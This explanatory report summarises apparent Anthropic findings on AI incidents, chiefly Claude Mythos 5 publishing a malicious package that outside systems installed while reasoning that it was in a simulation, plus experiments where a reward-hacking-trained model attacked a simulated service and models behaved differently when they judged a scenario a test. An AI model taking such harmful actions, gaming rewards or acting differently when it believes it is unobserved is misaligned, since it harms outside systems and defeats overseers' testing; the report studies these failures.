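The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

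Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier part of the task were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly but did not do so while pursuing its goal.

Training may have contributed to the mistake. Many of Claude's training tasks take place in simulated environments, where it was usually correct to assume that a website or system was not real. Anthropic suggests this may bias models towards the same conclusion whenever they are uncertain. If so, the models relied on a spurious correlation that failed once they reached the real internet.

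Anthropic had also left some relevant alignment tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around it. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and trained another version from it with a wider range of alignment tasks. In simulated scenarios, this version averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released model averaged 4.1, and the checkpoint they shared averaged 5.2. The released model's training had also penalised unnecessary questions, so the added tasks may not account for the whole difference.

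An Anthropic experiment adds to the evidence that rewarding cheating in training can make a model misbehave in situations unlike its training tasks. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its tasks, then placed it in a simulation based on another company's security incident. This version attacked a simulated outside service in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did so in any run.

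In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they wrote that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear how they would behave on systems they correctly identified as real.

The answer may differ between models. In the original blackmail study, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real than when it said the situation was a test. A simulation can therefore understate the danger from one model and overstate it for another.

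The four incidents show that the failure can happen under real conditions, but they are too few to show how common it is. The models were also carrying out cyberattack exercises without their usual safeguards, which is far from ordinary use. They kept to their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence. Still, the incidents exposed a serious weakness in pre-release testing, which had never included an exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

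Lindsey (2026), writing from inside Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, makes the broader and less favourable judgement that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This carries weight because the interpretability team investigates such failures, including the cybersecurity incidents, but Lindsey describes a general pattern and doesn't give a measured failure rate.

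Lindsey's account is also compatible with the success of the advice dataset, because it describes what often happens, while the best dataset shows how far alignment training can reach. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and call this repeated testing one of the most important parts of their work. Choosing the best of many datasets by their scores on one test can make the winner look better than it is, so its good result on the separate audit matters.
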